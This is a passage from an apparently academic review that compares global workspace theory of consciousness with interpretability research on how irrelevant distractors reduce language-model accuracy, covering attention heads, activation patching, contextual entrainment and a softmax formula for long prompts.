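Evidence for ignition is more mixed. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe ignition as a sudden, self-amplifying change in brain activity about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. They cite work in which identical stimuli presented at the threshold of perception produced two distinct groups of brain responses, as would be expected if entry were all-or-none.

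A large test of the theory was less favourable. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante et al., 2025), supporters of workspace theory and of a rival theory agreed in advance on what each predicted. The researchers then showed 256 people clearly visible stimuli for varying lengths of time. Workspace theorists expected ignition when a stimulus appeared and again when it disappeared, as the workspace updated its content, but the researchers generally did not find it at the disappearance.

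That result counts against the theory's account of how the workspace updates, and it makes ignition a less reliable sign that what someone is conscious of has changed. It is less relevant to competition. The stimuli were all easy to see, so the experiment did not compare contents that entered the workspace with contents that competing information kept out.

### Too weak, outcompeted or cut off

A person can fail to report a stimulus for several reasons. In 2006, Dehaene and other workspace theorists classified these reasons by how strong the signal from the stimulus is and whether the person is attending to it.

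Subliminal information is too weak to cause ignition, even if the person attends to it. A word shown for a few hundredths of a second between other shapes can be subliminal. It may still affect what the person does next, and attention can strengthen that effect without making the word visible. In one experiment with hidden numbers, the effect disappeared when people could not direct their attention to the right moment.

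Preconscious information is strong enough to enter the workspace but stays out because attention is elsewhere. In the 2006 account, a sensory store keeps such information active for a few hundred milliseconds. The information may enter once the workspace is free, as the second signal does in the psychological refractory period, or be erased first, as in the attentional blink. Information becomes conscious when it is strong enough, receives attention and spreads through the workspace.

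The classification therefore separates preconscious information, which lost a competition, from subliminal information, which was too weak to compete. It also suggests a test: information was preconscious if redirecting a person's attention to it is enough to make it reportable, and subliminal or even less accessible if it remains unreportable however hard the person attends.

Dehaene and colleagues apply the same idea to Sperling's letters. They hold that the whole array is preconscious and that people become conscious of the row they attend to. This is close to Chalmers's view of the experiment, and preconscious information is available in his sense.

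The 2006 paper lists three reasons why some information never becomes available. First, the brain may hold it only in the strengths of its connections, as with the rules of grammar that people follow but cannot state. Second, the information may exist only in the combined activity of many neurons, with no group of neurons that represents it explicitly. For example, the early visual cortex carries all the information needed to detect a face, but a person would not see the face without later areas that extract it. Third, neurons may represent the information explicitly but lack the two-way connections needed to form a loop with the workspace. Patients with damage to the fibres between brain areas can lose access in this way to words or colours that their brains still identify.

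Disconnection is the closest match to missing availability, because the information is in a usable form but cannot reach the processes that need it. The face example also applies to research on language models. A researcher might recover the number of boxes from a model's internal state by analysing thousands of values together, even if no later part of the model can do the same. This would show that the model encoded the number, but not that it could have used it.

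A distractor could cause more than one of these kinds of failure. It could occupy the workspace while the needed fact remains strong, as the first target does in an attentional blink. It could also weaken the needed fact, as surrounding shapes do when they hide a briefly shown word. In Lena's problem, the sentence about the brother might leave the 4 intact but unselected, or disturb how the model encodes the 4. Both would count as interference and the accuracy scores would look the same, but only the first would be a case of strong information losing a competition.

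### Why capacity might be limited

In the 1998 model, the limit comes from the wiring, because a pattern that takes over the workspace inhibits the others. This doesn't explain why a brain should have the limit, but one possible benefit is coherence. If the workspace broadcast both "red" and "green" in the Stroop task, the processors that control speech would have no basis for selecting one name. Broadcasting one content at a time gives every processor the same information to act on.

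An alternative explanation attributes interference to shared representations rather than to a channel's limited capacity. The Stroop network uses the same four naming units for words and ink colours. It cannot name a word and a different ink colour at once, because the two routes would send conflicting signals to those units. Separate sets of naming units would remove the conflict, but the network would then have to learn every colour name twice. Sharing lets a system apply what it learns in one task to others, but it also makes some tasks interfere when the system tries to do them together. On this explanation, handling one task at a time avoids such conflicts, and the system need not have a fixed number of slots.

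Dehaene and Naccache (2001) suggest that many unconscious processes can run in parallel, provided they do not make contradictory demands on the same processor. If they are right, contents can interfere without reaching the workspace, so interference alone does not show that a system has a workspace.

If the workspace has a limited number of slots, interference should depend mostly on how many items compete. If interference comes from shared representations, similar items should do more harm than unrelated ones, even when the number of items stays the same. In the GSM-IC experiment, on-topic sentences did more harm than off-topic ones. This fits shared representations better than a limit on slots, although it could also be explained by models misjudging the on-topic sentences as relevant.

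Workspace theorists are not entirely clear about the workspace's capacity. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache describe it as a bottleneck that can attend to only one representation at a time, but they also put typical estimates of human working memory at three or four slots. The numbers are compatible if one representation can include several items, or if working memory can hold items that are not currently in the workspace. In the problem about Lena's pencils, three or four slots would have room for the 4, the 6 and the 9, so a single irrelevant number need not displace anything, but if the workspace held only one number at a time, the problem would be difficult even without the brother.

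It is also unclear whether the theory needs a limit. Dehaene and Naccache call global broadcasting a "definitional feature" of conscious representations, but list ignition and limited capacity as signatures of conscious access. By that wording, a workspace could have such a large capacity that its contents seldom compete. However, they also define global availability as the ability to select information for deeper processing, and selection would have little purpose if everything could enter. They expect two tasks to interfere because the workspace is a limited resource.

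Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that global workspace theory has no clearly stated necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness. Albantakis, who works on the rival integrated information theory, cites an earlier argument that a network with only two outer neurons and a small workspace with connections that loop back on themselves would meet global workspace theory's functional criteria. A network that small would have very little to select from. Proponents generally deny that it would be conscious, but Albantakis points out that they have not said what else it would need.

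This uncertainty affects how strongly interference supports the claim that a model has a workspace. If a capacity limit is essential, a system whose contents never interfere has no workspace, so looking for interference is a test that the theory could fail. If a limit is optional, interference is merely compatible with the theory, and finding it provides less support. People who cite interference as evidence of a workspace need the stricter version of the theory, and must accept that a model with no interference would count against their claim.

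### Six predictions

The stricter version of the theory makes six predictions about a workspace under distraction, covering much more than a drop in accuracy. The missing-availability account predicts something different for most of these, so they are useful for comparing the two accounts in language models. However, a transformer could satisfy some of them for reasons unrelated to a workspace.

The most direct consequence of competition is that one item excludes another. If the 9 takes a place that the 4 would have had, then strengthening either number should weaken the model's use of the other. A drop in accuracy alone does not show this trade-off, since a model could keep both numbers and combine them wrongly.

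How interference grows with the number of distractors depends on the size of the workspace. A large workspace might hold several distractors before any needed fact dropped out, so unchanged performance with one or two distractors would prove little. But the theory predicts that distractors will eventually crowd out needed facts if their number keeps growing. By contrast, information with no route to the processes that need it would be equally useless with one distractor or 15.

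Dehaene and Naccache describe people with damage to the right parietal lobe who, when shown two objects side by side, report only the one on the right. They see the left-hand object normally when it appears alone in the same place, so its failure to reach consciousness depended on the competing object.

Deleting the distractor is too crude a test of recovery in language models. The model solves the problem without the distractor by definition, so some recovery is guaranteed, and it shows only that the model can sometimes use the fact. The distractor might still have damaged the encoding of the fact or blocked its route through the model, and deleting the distractor would undo either effect. A more informative test would keep the distractor in the prompt but reduce its influence inside the model, or direct the model back to the boxes. If the model could then use the 4, the 4 must have survived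 in a usable form.

Testing for all-or-none entry requires varying the strength of the needed fact gradually. The fact should stay out of the workspace below some threshold and be fully used above it. Near the threshold, identical attempts should split into those that use the fact fully and those that don't use it at all. A final answer of 24 or 33 cannot test this prediction. Answers are discrete even when the process behind them is gradual, so the evidence has to come from inside the model.

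Wide usability means that a system can use the winning information for many purposes. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which people saw the word GREEN or RED before a coloured target, and the word named the wrong colour on 75% of trials. People who could see the word learned to expect the other colour, so they responded faster when word and colour conflicted. When a mask hid the word, the word still influenced their responses, but they could not use this strategy. If the brother's 9 has entered a workspace, a model should be able to report it, compare it with other numbers and say whose pens it counts, as well as add it to 24.

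Whether automatic tasks are spared is the weakest test of the two accounts, because both allow for it. In workspace theory, practised tasks continue because they do not need the workspace. If the information is not generally available, a specialised process may still use what it holds locally, as when a patient's hand responds accurately to an object they say they cannot see. Comparing an automatic task with a flexible one that uses the same fact is a better test. If the cause is competition, adding a distractor should harm the flexible task much more than the automatic one, whereas if the information is not generally available, the flexible task should fail with or without the distractor.

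The table takes missing availability in its strict form, in which the needed fact never has a route to the processes that need it.

| Prediction | Competition for a workspace | Missing availability |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Use of the needed fact falls as use of the distractor rises, and the reverse | No trade-off, because the needed fact stays out whatever the distractor does |
| Growth with load | Once the workspace is full, more competitors cause more omissions | The number of competitors makes no difference |
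| Recovery | The needed fact becomes usable when the competitor loses its influence | The needed fact remains unusable |
| All-or-none entry | Use of a fact jumps once its strength passes a threshold | Strengthening the fact produces no jump |
| Wide usability | Report, reasoning and other flexible tasks can all use whatever wins, including a distractor | At most a few specialised processes can use the needed fact, with no prediction about the distractor |
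| Sparing of automatic tasks | A distractor harms flexible tasks but largely spares practised ones | Practised tasks may use the fact locally, while flexible tasks fail even without a distractor |

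## Is the needed information still usable when a distractor wins?

Weakening a distractor's influence should make a needed fact usable again if the distractor was only keeping it out of a workspace, but should change nothing if the fact has no route to the processes that need it. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by intervening inside the model while leaving the distractor in the prompt. They have often recovered about half of the lost answers, and sometimes more. The conclusion we can draw from a recovery depends on how the model lost the answer.

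### Four kinds of failure

In Lena's problem, the model might never encode the number of boxes. It might encode the number but fail to retrieve it when working out the answer. It might retrieve everything it needs and give some support to 24, but give more support to another answer. Or it might use the 4 and the 6 correctly and then add the brother's 9.

| Failure | Observation that would identify it |
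|---|---|
| Never encoded | Researchers cannot read the fact from the model's internal states, and redirecting attention does not restore the answer |
| Encoded but not retrieved | The fact is intact where it entered the model but has little effect on the answer, and stronger attention to it restores the answer |
| Retrieved but outweighed | The right answer keeps its support while a rival overtakes it, and weakening the rival is enough to restore the answer |
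| Used together with the distractor | Changing the needed fact changes the wrong answer in step |

Changing a needed number in the problem tests for combined use without looking inside the model. If Lena buys 5 boxes instead of 4, a model that adds the brother's pens will change its answer from 33 to 39, while a model that has lost the number of boxes will still answer 6.

Studying the other failures requires evidence from inside the model, which researchers get in three main ways. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from the model's vectors. They can use activation patching, which means copying a vector from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changes. They can also block attention between chosen positions so that no information passes directly between them.

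The order of the words rules out some encoding failures. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the sentence about Lena's brother cannot change the vectors at "4 boxes of 6 pencils", which come before it. Those vectors are identical in both versions of the problem, and the model reaches 24 from them when the sentence about the brother is left out. The same is true of GSM-IC, where Shi and colleagues put the irrelevant sentence just before the question. In these problems, the distractor can disturb only what the model computes afterwards, at the question and in its working. However, a distractor at the start of the prompt can affect every vector that follows.

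### Is the fact encoded?

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They put an unrelated sentence, such as "Computers are useful", before incomplete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". As a model processes "Germany", its layers add information associated with the country to that word's vector. By the researchers' measure, the sentence about computers left this information effectively unchanged, but it lowered the logit of "Berlin", the raw score that a model converts into a probability, by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as when the prompt wrongly stated that the capital was Munich.

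The model can therefore lose support for an answer without losing what it has encoded about the subject. But the measure covers associations with Germany in general, so the link to Berlin in particular may not have been intact.

In arithmetic problems, a model also needs to encode which quantities matter. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on computer-generated school arithmetic problems. A question about the backpacks at one school might include the number of film studios at another, which was not needed for the answer. The model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and almost never calculated an unnecessary quantity in its written solutions.

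Probes suggested how the model did this. Before it wrote anything, its internal states distinguished the quantities needed for the answer from the rest. Even before the question appeared, those states encoded with good accuracy which quantities depended on which others. Ye and colleagues could also predict some of the model's mistakes from its internal states before it began to write, so at least some errors arose before the written solution rather than during it.

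This shows that a transformer can learn to encode relevance. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because this model was trained only on problems whose solutions left out the unnecessary quantities. A model trained on ordinary textbooks, where nearly every number is needed, may not distinguish necessary quantities from unnecessary ones.

Decoding a fact with a probe also does not show that the model can use it. The probe may combine values in a way that no later layer does, or the fact may sit at a position that attention seldom reads or in a form that does not affect the output. To show that the model uses what the probe decodes, researchers have to alter the encoded fact and check that the answer changes accordingly. A failed probe is inconclusive too, since most probes detect only simple patterns and the model may store the fact in a more complicated one.

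A successful probe is easy to overinterpret. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between models' internal states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They used this average to choose answers to new questions, and on two factual tests it beat the models' own probabilities by up to 32 percentage points. They concluded that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs use. But the 50 labelled examples gave the method guidance that the models had not received. The paper has since appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that the researchers no longer hold their original view.

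### Redirecting attention

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing recovery directly in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*. They asked Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and supplied 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The model answered 59% of the questions correctly with all 20 documents and 84.7% with the relevant one alone. With only the 19 irrelevant documents, it answered 27.6% correctly, so it could not often have answered from memory.

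Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, which each assign their own weights. Zhu and colleagues identified the 20 of 672 heads that attended most to the relevant document and made them attend to it more. Accuracy rose to 91.6%, even with all 19 distractors still in the prompt. When they instead reduced these heads' attention to the document, accuracy fell to 32%. Increasing attention in a similar number of randomly chosen heads barely helped.

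Their measurements of the unaltered model also support this. When the model answered correctly, the head most focused on the relevant document gave it 29% of its attention, against 12.5% for the irrelevant document that received the most. When the model answered wrongly, the relevant document's share was 10.6% and the irrelevant document's was 20.2%.

This result is what we would expect if retrieval had failed. The model had the information in a usable form and used it once attention was weighted towards it, which is incompatible with the strict claim that the information was unavailable. But the researchers had to specify which document was relevant, so they made the selection that the model had failed to make. A trained adjustment that did not need this label raised accuracy only to 67.1%. The intervention must also have done more than undo the distraction, because its 91.6% accuracy is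 higher than the model's score with no distractors.

*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, November 2026) used blocked attention to find where the damage occurs in vision-language models, which convert images into tokens and process them together with text. The study added up to five irrelevant images to each of 9,052 multiple-choice questions about single images. Adding five lowered the accuracy of three models by an average of 13.3 points. Black images of the same size lowered it by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from what the images showed and not from the longer input.

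Qwen2.5-VL could usually identify the relevant image, and on questions about object size it picked the right one out of six in 99.4% of cases. Yet when the other images were present, the share of these questions it answered correctly under every ordering of the options fell from 70.7% to 36.4%. Across all the benchmarks, naming the right image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost. Instructions to ignore irrelevant information similarly gave only modest gains on word problems. Accuracy returned to normal when the researchers removed the other images after the model had chosen correctly. These errors are hard to explain as failures to identify the relevant image, because the other images affected the model's answers even when it could identify the right one.

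Huynh and colleagues then blocked attention in layers 9 to 17 of 28. They counted a question as broken if the model got it right under every order of the options when there were no distractors, but not when there were five.

| Connections blocked | Broken questions repaired | Questions damaged that the model had got right |
|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything | 56% | 5% |
| From distractors to text | 47% | 5% |
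| Between images | 10% | 57% |
| From distractors directly to the answer position | 3% | 2% |

Blocking the distractors' direct path to the position where the model produces its answer repaired almost none of the questions. It should have repaired many if the distractors did their harm by competing at that position. This fits the finding that the answer position gives over 90% of its attention to text. The words of the question collect visual information first, and the answer position then gets it from them. The relevant image received 57 to 66% of the attention that the question's words gave to images when there was one distractor, and 23 to 39% when there were five. By the time the model forms an answer, its representation of the question already contains information from the wrong images.

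The middle layers matter most. Blocking the path from distractors to text in just the nine middle layers repaired 47% of broken questions, compared with 57% when it was blocked in all 28 layers. Blocking it only in earlier or only in later layers usually repaired far fewer.

For the 47%, the relevant image must have remained usable, because the model answered correctly from it with the distractors still present. But the result does not distinguish well between failed retrieval and outweighing, because when the question's words can no longer attend to the distractors, they take in less irrelevant material and also give more weight to everything else, including the relevant image. It is also unclear why no intervention repaired some questions. The distractors may have affected them outside these layers, or disturbed the encoding of the relevant image.

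### Is the right answer outweighed?

In the simplest case, a distractor outweighs the right answer because its words become more likely just by being in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. If a prompt mentions that Japan is in Asia and then asks which continent Greece is on, "Asia" becomes a likelier answer. Even a random word such as "Promotion" at the start of the prompt becomes likelier, though it could not answer the question, so the effect does not depend on meaning. These words usually start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and entrainment can multiply it by 10 to 100. False statements have a stronger effect than true ones.

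To find the cause, the researchers searched for the smallest set of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that removes the effect when switched off. For questions about capital cities, the set they found contains 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. The table shows average results on test questions, where rank 1 is the model's most likely next token.

| | No distracting sentence | Distracting sentence | Distracting sentence, 36 heads off |
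|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distractor | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Gap between them | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |
| Rank of the right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of the distractor | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads moved the output most of the way back to its undistracted state, with little effect on the model's other abilities. But the right answer ranked first throughout, so this test cannot show a lost answer becoming usable again. Each point of difference in logits multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so even the smallest gap in the table favours the right answer by roughly 2,000 to 1. The distracting sentence slightly raised the right answer's logit as well as the distractor's, perhaps because it indicated that the model should name a city.

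Niu and colleagues found different sets of heads for different relations, such as a country's capital or a fruit's colour, and concluded that the heads were specific to each relation. Two later studies suggest that many are shared. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for such heads in the same model across 19 relations. When they switched off the 80 heads that worked best overall, the gap between the right answer and the distractor regained 146% of what it had lost, compared with 140% for sets chosen separately for each relation. A figure above 100% means the gap was wider than it had been without the distractor. The separate searches had also found 75 of the 80 shared heads at least once. Some specialisation remained, because a set chosen for one relation worked best on that relation.

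Liu and Chu (2026) found in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* that entrainment also applies to whole sentences. After reading "Paris is part of France", a model becomes more likely to produce that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in. They observed this across 26 models, and the effect was generally weaker in larger ones, except when the sentence was false.

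Liu and Chu also measured accuracy, so their results are more informative about recovery. Across six models, average accuracy was 77.5% without a distracting sentence and 60.7% with a true but irrelevant one. Switching off the 2 to 4% of heads that most relations shared cut entrainment roughly in half but raised accuracy only to 64.5%. Switching off the heads for each relation removed nearly all the entrainment, yet accuracy reached only 62.1%. The intervention itself accounts for part of the shortfall, since switching off the relation-specific heads lowered accuracy by 6.8 points even without a distractor.

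Results varied widely around the average. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B recovered almost completely, from 77.7% to 82.2%, compared with 82.8% without a distractor. The base version of Gemma-2-9B fell from 61.5% to 7.8% with a distractor and recovered only to 9.3%. So in some models, most of the harm must come from something other than the extra probability of words in the prompt.

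Kukreja and colleagues found a likely candidate by looking for heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the right answer when it was present. None of the 20 heads that best fit this description were entrainment heads. The information these heads took from the irrelevant sentence made that sentence's own words more likely but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support because the same heads contributed less from the question, including from words such as "Germany" and "capital". This is closer to failed retrieval than to outweighing, since the information is still there but contributes less.

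The researchers then stopped about ten of these heads from attending to the added context in each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had chosen the heads using simple factual sentences, but the intervention worked on four quite different tests, including GSM-IC and GSM-DC. On average, it recovered 57% of the accuracy that distractors had cost. The researchers had to specify which tokens were context.

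Another of their interventions recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the information survived. At one layer, the researchers replaced the whole vector at the final position with the vector from a run without the distractor. That vector may already contain much of the answer, so the model could answer correctly even if the distracted run had lost the information completely. When they blocked attention instead, the model had to find the answer using vectors it had computed with the distractor present.

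This result seems to conflict with the 3% that Huynh and colleagues repaired by blocking the direct path to the answer position, because Kukreja and colleagues also blocked attention from the final position. The kind of input may explain the difference. Qwen2.5-VL takes little information directly from images when it answers, whereas a text model may take information from an irrelevant sentence both directly and through the question. The route by which a distractor causes errors probably varies with the task and the model.

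### Weakening the distractor is not always enough

A familiar meaning can interfere with a new one in much the same way as an irrelevant sentence. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested this with a version of the Stroop task. A prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The target is "forest", because the definition has replaced the usual meaning, and the distractor is "hospital". In a neutral version, a word with no strong association to either, such as "class", takes the place of "doctor". Wang scores each prompt by

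S = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

and measures interference as the neutral score minus the score with the familiar word. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the average neutral score was 16.64 and the score with "doctor" was 8.03, an interference of 8.61. The model still preferred "forest" by about 3,000 to 1, so this too is a narrower lead and not a lost answer. Interference was positive on average in all 11 models that Wang tested.

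Wang then tried to restore the lead in five of these models by copying vectors from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one. The vectors came from the word that the prompt defines, its new meaning, and the word in the question. Copying all three recovered between 92% and 106% of the lost lead.

In a second test, Wang kept two of the vectors but took the one at the new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. In Gemma-2-2B, the original patch had lowered the distractor's logit by 3.7 and raised the target's by 0.2. The mismatched patch lowered the distractor's logit more, by 6.0, but it also lowered the target's by 8.0. The target's lead was therefore smaller than before any patching, even though the distractor was weaker.

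In Lena's problem, suppressing the brother's 9 would therefore not restore 24 if the model had also lost its support for 24. But the experiment differs from such problems. The five models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the patching used only pairs of opposites, such as a rule that "small" means "big". The competition came from associations the models had learned in training, not from irrelevant context. The mismatched vectors also usually came from items with a different target word, so we would expect them to reduce support for the right one. Wang acknowledges that a better test would use another item with the same target.

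### When the model uses everything

Redirecting attention to the needed facts should not help a model that has already used them, as o1-mini had when it subtracted the five small kiwis. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) studied errors of this kind in Llama-3.3-70B, which is much larger than the models in the other experiments.

They compared problems containing a misleading clause with versions containing a neutral clause of the same length and with the same numbers. In 346 pairs, the model failed only with the misleading clause. For these pairs, they copied the model's vectors for the whole problem from the neutral version into the misleading one. Copying at layers up to 22 of 80 transferred the right answer almost completely, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Separate experiments indicated that the model chooses the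 operations by layer 36 and inserts the numbers at about layer 40. The misleading clause therefore seems to corrupt the choice of operations before the model inserts the numbers. In Lena's case, the model would have chosen to multiply two numbers and add a third before it filled in 4, 6 and 9.

The researchers also found 134 heads in the planning layers that attended to the misleading clause but worked against using it. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, with the clause still in the prompt. Doubling a similar number of random heads elsewhere corrected 19%, so almost any disturbance could fix some of the failures. Doubling the heads that favoured the misleading clause also corrected 33%, so it is doubtful that the two groups simply have opposite effects. There is stronger evidence that these heads are involved in planning. When Qu and Gomes switched off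 both groups on problems that the model normally solves, 91% of the failures they sampled had wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% when they switched off random heads.

In these failures, the numbers were available and the model accessed them, but it did not use the fact that the clause was irrelevant. Nobody has shown whether it encoded that fact. Qu and Gomes trained probes for names, operations, numbers and final answers, but not for relevance. A relevance probe like the one Ye and colleagues used could show whether the model encoded the small kiwis as irrelevant and subtracted them anyway, or encoded them as relevant from the start.

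## Is attention in a transformer a competition for a workspace?

Attention is an obvious place to look for the competition that workspace theory describes, because blocking or redirecting it can often restore an answer that a model loses when a distractor is present. Passages in a prompt compete for attention because each head has a fixed total of weight to distribute, so any weight on a distractor leaves less for other tokens. But workspace theory requires competition for a channel that the whole system shares, and a transformer has hundreds or thousands of heads that each distribute their weight separately.

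### How a distractor takes weight

At the current position, a head computes a vector called a query, which represents roughly what information would be useful there. It also computes a key for every token it can attend to, which represents roughly what that token offers. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score, and the closer the match, the higher the score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

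weight on token j = exp(z_j) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k)

Here z_j is the score of token j, and exp(z) means e raised to the power z. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one.

Suppose one head, at the end of Lena's problem, gives "4" and "6" a score of 2 and "9" a score of 0, while all the other tokens score too low to matter. The exponentials are about 7.4, 7.4 and 1, so the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. If the brother owned 9 pencils instead of 9 pens, the "9" might match the question just as well and also score 2. Each number would then receive a weight of 0.33. The "4" would still score 2 but would lose more than a quarter of its weight.

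This may be one reason on-topic sentences did more harm than unrelated ones in GSM-IC. They resemble what the question asks for, so they would get higher attention scores and receive more weight.

### A formula for long prompts

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, extended this calculation to prompts with many passages, only one of which, the target, contains the answer. Their hard distractors are passages on the topic of the question that do not answer it. The rest of the prompt is mostly weaker distractors, which have little to do with the question. The weight that the last token of the prompt gives to the target is

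α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

- α(p) is the total attention weight on the target passage.
- p is the proportion of the distracting text that consists of hard distractors, from 0 to 1.
- a = T_d × exp(−Δ_e) is the total pull of the distractors if all of them are weak. T_d is the number of distractor tokens, and Δ_e is how far the average score of a weak distractor falls below the target's.
- b = T_d × exp(−Δ_h) is their total pull if all of them are hard. Δ_h is the corresponding gap for hard distractors, and it is smaller because they match the question better.
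- c = T_o × exp(−Δ_o) is the pull of everything else, such as the question and the instructions. T_o is the number of those tokens, and Δ_o is their gap from the target.

The formula is the softmax function with the numerator and denominator divided by the target's contribution, which becomes the 1 in the denominator. It uses a passage's average score for every token in that passage. The published derivation also leaves out the length of the target. Strictly, a, b and c should each be divided by the number of tokens in the target, but this does not change the general shape of the curve.

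When a = 2, b = 100 and c = 0, the denominator with no hard distractors is 1 + 2 = 3, so the target's weight is 0.33. If a tenth of the distractors are hard, the denominator is 1 + 1.8 + 10 = 12.8 and the weight is 0.08. If all of them are hard, the weight is 1/101, or 0.01. Making the first tenth of the distractors hard therefore causes 79% of the total fall in the target's weight.

Each 10-percentage-point increase in p adds 9.8 to the denominator. Adding 9.8 to 3 cuts the weight by more than three-quarters, but adding it to 91.2, the denominator at 90%, cuts the weight by only a tenth. Gao and colleagues prove that whenever b is larger than a, the weight falls as p rises, but ever more slowly.

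The same arithmetic explains why removing most of the hard distractors may not help much. Removing 90% of them raises the attention weight only from 0.01 to 0.08, and most of the recovery comes from removing the last 10%.

To check that b is much larger than a, Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B, using only retrieval heads, the 1 to 2% of heads that most strongly pick out relevant text. Weak distractors scored about 7 to 10 below the target, and hard ones only 2 to 3 below. The average difference was 5.83, so a token in a hard distractor received about 340 times as much attention as a token in a weak one. At that ratio, if a tenth of the distractors are hard, they receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

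The difference shrank from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were, although the formula assumes it is constant. This makes the real curve even steeper at the start, because the first hard distractors have the greatest advantage over the text around them.

### Does accuracy fall in the same way?

Gao and colleagues tested this with four sets of factual questions. They kept the prompt length fixed and varied the proportion of hard distractors, using 200 questions for each setting. These distractors were Wikipedia passages that a search had matched to the question, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check that they did not contain the answer. The weaker text was either a repeated filler sentence about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages.

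The table compares the worked example with Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, one of the four sets. The prompts are 128,000 tokens long, with filler as the weaker text. The example's values for a and b are illustrative and do not come from this model.

| Hard distractors | Weight on target in the example | Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 87.0% |
| 1% | 0.25 | 85.5% |
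| 5% | 0.13 | 76.0% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 72.5% |
| 40% | 0.02 | 66.0% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 62.0% |

The first tenth of the hard distractors accounted for 14.5 of the 25 points the model lost, or 58%. If every hard distractor did equal harm, the figure would be 10%. The paper's text gives the 58% figure for Qwen2.5-7B, but its detailed results show 58% for Llama-3.1-8B and 63% for Qwen.

The first tenth, though a small proportion, contained about a hundred hard distractors, because each passage had roughly 100 to 150 tokens and a prompt of this length held about a thousand passages. In the 1% condition, which had around ten hard distractors, accuracy was 1.5 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 200 questions.

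In prompts of 4,000 tokens, the early drop mostly disappeared. Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing in the first tenth on two of the four question sets with filler. The formula can partly explain this. If the prompt is 32 times shorter, a and b are also 32 times smaller. In the worked example, only 30% of the fall in weight then comes in the first tenth.

The formula explains attention better than it explains accuracy. In the worked example, the target keeps 3% of its original weight, and the pull that Gao and colleagues measured implies a similarly severe loss. Yet Llama-3.1-8B answered 62% of the questions when every distractor was hard. It may have learned some answers in training, but it can probably also use a passage that gets much less than its full attention.

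Another experiment is hard to explain by attention to the target alone. Gao and colleagues shortened prompts from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing either hard distractors or random passages. Removing hard distractors cut the hard text from about 102,000 tokens to 21,000, which by the formula should have greatly increased attention to the target. Removing random passages left about 26,000 tokens of hard text in place, so it should have increased attention much less, unless random passages attract far more attention than filler does. But accuracy rose by nearly the same amount either way. The results diverged only below 47,000 tokens, when one method had removed almost all the hard text. Longer prompts therefore seem to do some harm that competition from hard distractors does not explain.

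Gao and colleagues also tried sharpening attention by dividing every score by 0.9 before softmax, which should favour the highest-scoring passage. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it. Better causal evidence comes from the earlier experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, in which directing 20 heads towards the relevant document restored many lost answers.

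### Many small competitions

When one item wins a competition for a workspace, the rest of the system has to work with that item. Attention has no step that selects a single winner for the whole model. One head can give most of its weight to the brother's 9 while another gives most of its weight to the 4, and the model adds the heads' outputs to the residual stream without first choosing between the numbers.

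The retrieval heads somewhat weaken this objection. If only 10 to 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B do most of the retrieval of relevant text, a distractor that draws most of their attention could affect everything the model does with the prompt. But heads with similar functions could still attend to different passages, and to act as one channel, they would have to admit and exclude the same contents.

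Attention also mixes contents that a workspace would separate. When the 4, the 6 and the 9 each receive a weight of 0.33, the head's output includes information from all three. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, whereas in the 1998 workspace model the winning pattern inhibits its rivals. A single vector can also represent many things at once. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a language model can pack concepts into shared dimensions without interference, as long as few of them are active together.

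Attention need not be this soft. If one token scores 10 higher than another, it receives about 22,000 times as much weight, which in practice is close to all-or-none. Training could therefore produce heads that select almost as sharply as a workspace is supposed to, although the architecture does not require it.

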